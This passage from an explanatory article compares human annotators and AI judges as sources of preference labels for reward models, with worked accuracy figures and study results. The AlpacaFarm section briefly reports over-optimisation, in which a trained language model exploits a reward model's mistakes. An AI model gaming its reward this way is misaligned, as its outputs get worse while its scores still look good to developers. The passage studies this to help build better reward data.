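If 60% of people prefer the short answer about the necklace, its score should be ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the other answer's. A majority vote turns that 60% into a win, which pushes the scores further apart than the votes justify. Training on every individual vote avoids this. But if each response gets a single score, the best gap is zero both when everyone is indifferent and when half the people strongly prefer each side, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases. For this reason, *Diverging Preferences* proposes reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at identifying the pairs that divide people.

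Annotators also need a way to say that both responses are acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a retitled version of the paper on missing gold labels, stresses how much the way researchers ask for ratings matters. Suppose annotators would accept either necklace answer but have to choose one, and 60% choose the short one. A judge that picks the short answer gets full marks, and a judge that calls a tie gets none. If annotators could mark every answer they would accept, most would mark both, and the tie would be right.

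On Arena, even the person who asked the question doesn't always name a winner. Han and Kim removed about 25,000 of 92,000 votes (27%) before sampling their comparisons because the user had called a tie or rejected both responses.

In disputes about intent, the person's reason for wanting the answer is the most useful thing to record. A sentence such as "I needed a number for a worksheet" would let a later annotator or judge apply the same standard. It would also show when a voter chose a response that didn't serve their own purpose, which a vote alone can't show.

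## What do the disputes show about each source as training data?

A source that is right in most disputes can still provide worse training data. A dispute compares two labels, while a reward model learns from thousands or millions. Random errors partly cancel when researchers pool labels or fit a model to them, but systematic errors don't, so the model learns them.

### Three annotators, five annotators and one judge

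In the running example, a judge is right 90% of the time, an annotator is right 80% of the time, and the judge wins 69% of their disputes. Now suppose three such annotators label every pair and err independently. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

The majority of five annotators is right 94.2% of the time. A judge that repeats its own errors stays at 90% however many times researchers ask it. That judge would therefore be right in 69% of its disputes with one annotator, 51% with the majority of three and 36% with the majority of five.

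Many preference datasets have just one label per pair, but fitting a reward model also pools labels, because many pairs share the same features. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the better kind of response still wins more often than it loses, so the model can learn to prefer it, though it needs more data. The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 1 / (2a − 1)², where a is their accuracy, so a developer needs about 1.8 times as many 80% labels as 90% labels. AI labels are so cheap that using an AI judge usually costs less when all errors are random.

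Real annotators share some tastes, though. Suppose the wrong response is the more confident one in a fifth of the pairs, and each annotator picks the right response in only 30% of those pairs. If each annotator is right on 92.5% of the other pairs, overall accuracy stays at 80%.

| Annotators pooled | Independent errors | Shared liking for confident style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 83.0% |
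| 5 | 94.2% | 83.0% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80.0% |

Pooling removes nearly all the mistakes on ordinary pairs, but it makes the labels on the confident pairs worse. With a very large crowd, accuracy returns to 80% and every remaining error favours confident style. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to reward confidence, and a language model trained with it would more often be confidently wrong.

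The judge's 10% could be just as harmful if its mistakes all favour, say, longer responses. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires several labels from each source on the same pairs.

### Bias and variance in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to have AI models imitate human preference labels, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. To check the imitation, they hired 16 Mechanical Turk workers who had agreed with them on more than 70% of a set of test questions.

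Variance here means how often one label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. Bias means how often the majority of four labels from a source differs from the majority of four human labels.

The crowdworkers had a variance of about 0.35, compared with 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt. One of the best GPT-4 prompts had a bias of 0.33. GPT-4 was therefore consistent but differed from the crowd on about a third of pairs, and asking it again would not have brought it much closer. The researchers also built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from three models. When they randomly flipped a quarter of the pool's labels, its variance rose from 0.26 to 0.43, while its bias barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.35.

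The crowd's bias is defined as zero, so any mistake that most crowdworkers share counts as the right answer, and a judge that avoids it looks biased. The bias figures are probably also too high, because with a variance of 0.35, two groups of four people would often reach different majorities.

Measuring bias this way also misses preferences that people and models share. The crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. Training on the human labels increased the average response length from 278 characters to 683 after 40 training steps.

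Some of the extra text was wrong. When the researchers asked who made Berlin, the original model credited the German people in one sentence. The model trained on human labels gave a long history in which Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, was a mayor. The model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". These are single examples, but Dubois and colleagues say it was unclear whether training had improved accuracy.

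Random errors also did damage. When a language model trains hard against a reward model, it eventually exploits the reward model's mistakes and its responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues saw this with human labels and noisy simulated labels, but not with GPT-4's consistent labels. In a separate test, flipping 25% of the labels caused over-optimisation, but flipping 17.5% did not. So 10,000 pairs were too few for the noise to cancel completely.

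This comparison favors GPT-4, because GPT-4 also evaluated the models trained on its labels. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences would still have scored well. In a fairer test, people then evaluated all the models against the same reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003.

| Labels used for training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
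| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated, with added noise | 43% |

The human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's but still produced the better model, probably because they were closer to what the evaluators liked. But the evaluators were also crowdworkers, so if both groups preferred long answers, that would have helped the model trained on human labels. That model's five-point lead is only about twice its standard error, and GPT-4 has long been out of date.

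### Why nine judges count as about two

Developers sometimes try to remove a judge's bias by taking a majority vote of several models. This works well only if the models make mistakes on different items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven developers overlap, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three of the tests used short texts that 100 people had labelled. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the majority of the 100 people, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. If the average correlation is φ, a panel of k judges is worth about

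k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
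| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have scored about 94% on MNLI. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse on MNLI than a simple majority vote.

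Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If most of the 100 people misread a sentence, nine careful judges would all be marked wrong on it. That can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

A panel can still be useful. Kohli picked the best judge using the answer key, which a developer labelling new data doesn't have. On MNLI, a judge chosen at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel was 4.5 points better.

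Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three text tests. This probably overstates how independent people are, because the standard was the majority vote of the same group, so an error that most people share is not counted as an error. AlpacaFarm's figure of zero human bias has the same problem.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges' verdicts on whether sources support a report's claims. When the judges disagreed, no single judge reliably matched the human adjudicators' label. The paper suggests that developers could make training rewards less noisy by choosing judges that agree closely or by combining judges that disagree. Judges that agree closely would give more consistent rewards, but not more accurate ones if they agree because they share mistakes.

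### Keep, flip or remove

A developer who finds that a judge disputes a human label can keep the label, flip it or remove the pair. In the running example, keeping every label leaves the data 80% accurate. Flipping every disputed label makes it 90% accurate, because every label then matches the judge's. Removing the disputed pairs leaves 74% of the data, and 97% of the remaining labels are right (72 of every 74).

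Removing disputed pairs looks that good only because the two sources rarely make the same mistake. If both were wrong on the same 20% of pairs and still disagreed on 26%, the remaining labels would be 73% accurate. Removal also discards harder pairs, which may be the most useful for training a reward model.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tried these options on four public preference datasets that include some AI-generated labels. They trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data, then scored each trained model's responses with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

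| Treatment of disputed pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Flip if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip if most of six reward models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

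Flipping the labels that GPT-4o disputed made the trained model worse on all four datasets, while removing those pairs helped on three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the six reward models had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so flipping the label doesn't fix the pair. Some of the flagged labels were already correct.

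The six reward models did better than GPT-4o, but a seventh reward model did the scoring. If its preferences were similar to theirs, its scores would have favoured the data they had cleaned. Yeh and Li also had no correct labels to check against, so they can't say how many of the removed labels were wrong.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* measures the effect on reward models directly. Its researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added new preference pairs checked by either people or AI judges. Checking by AI judges alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a second experiment, they varied what the annotators had to work with.

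| What the annotators used | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| Also guidelines written for each pair | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, running code and AI assistants | +3.2 |

The researchers used a different set of pairs in each condition, which alone could cause differences of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point difference may be due to the choice of pairs. Quick human labels and unaided AI labels both added very little in these experiments, while labels from people with time and tools added a lot. AI assistants helped produce the best human labels, although the annotators had to make the final decision.

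Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the starting model. If their errors had been purely random, that much data should have helped, so many of the errors were probably systematic. The pairs may also have contained little new information.

Flipping labels worked better for the Skywork team than for Yeh and Li. When the team added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the average score of its largest reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The team had stronger grounds for each flip because its checks drew on human-verified labels, and the flipped pairs also made the dataset larger. Nahum's team likewise reported gains from changing only the labels that its panel confidently contradicted. A dispute alone doesn't seem to be enough reason to flip a label.

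### Sending the right pairs to people

Careful human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Miranda's routing method for MultiPref, "Hybrid Preferences", is meant to do this. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels.
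2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Where it strongly disagrees, they flip the label automatically.
3. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look safest. Then they repeat the process.

When humans labeled 6% of the dialogue pairs, the reward model's accuracy on test data rose to 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. When they labeled 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then trained a language model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

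| Source of the labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than even the all-human ones, but the experiment involved no new human labeling. The "human" labels were the datasets' existing ones, after a reward model had flipped those it disagreed with (25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels). Xu and colleagues treated these altered labels as the truth, which probably made the task easier because their method also uses a reward model to find mistakes.

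A reward model can find random mistakes because they don't fit the pattern of the other labels. But if GPT-4o consistently makes the same mistake, it becomes part of the pattern, and the first reward model will learn it with confidence. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check some of the pairs that look safest, but those checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. A larger random sample would give much better protection.

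On questions of taste, an AI judge may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a small model predict the preferences of people described in short profiles. They used three larger models to estimate where the small model was wrong, then used their human labels on those cases, giving priority to a chosen group and to the people whose preferences it predicted worst. Replacing 20% of the AI labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The preferences were synthetic, so the result still needs testing on real people.

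Simpler signs of reliability don't seem to help with judgments of taste. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* tried giving more weight to comparisons that looked trustworthy, such as those where the annotator spoke better English or other judges agreed. This didn't meaningfully improve results on any of six preference datasets. If many of the disagreements reflect real differences in taste, there may be few bad labels to detect.

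### Likely errors by type of item

A judge's average accuracy can hide large differences between types of item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists results for several judges from 2025. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort made no mistakes on the coding pairs but chose correctly on only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. On RewardBench 2, where a judge has to find the best of several responses, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% on factual accuracy and 41.9% on following precise instructions. Newer judges are probably better at both, but precise instructions were clearly a weakness last year.

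On specialised questions, a judge may also repeat the crowd's mistakes. When the expert and crowd majorities in MultiPref differed, the three small judges in *Whose Gold?* matched the crowd on 40% to 46% of pairs and the experts on 33% to 34%. Jha suspects that reward models would inherit such differences between groups of annotators, but didn't train any to test this.

| Type of item | Likelier source of error | Strength of the evidence |
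|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Crowdworkers, if the judge is a strong 2026 model. Cheap or older judges also make many errors. | Strong that crowdworkers miss errors and that the best judges catch most of them. No direct comparison of the two on the same recent pairs. |
| Specialised knowledge | Crowdworkers, and any judge that couldn't answer the question itself. They may make the same mistakes. | Moderate. Experts can name specific errors, but the studies are small or use older judges. |
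| Instruction following | Unclear. People overlook requirements when they hurry, and judges from 2025 often failed on precise instructions. | Weak. Few studies separate this from overall quality. |
| Taste | Often neither. A judge is the likelier source of systematic error if it always favours a style that users don't. | Strong that people differ. Weak on how much of any one dispute is error. |
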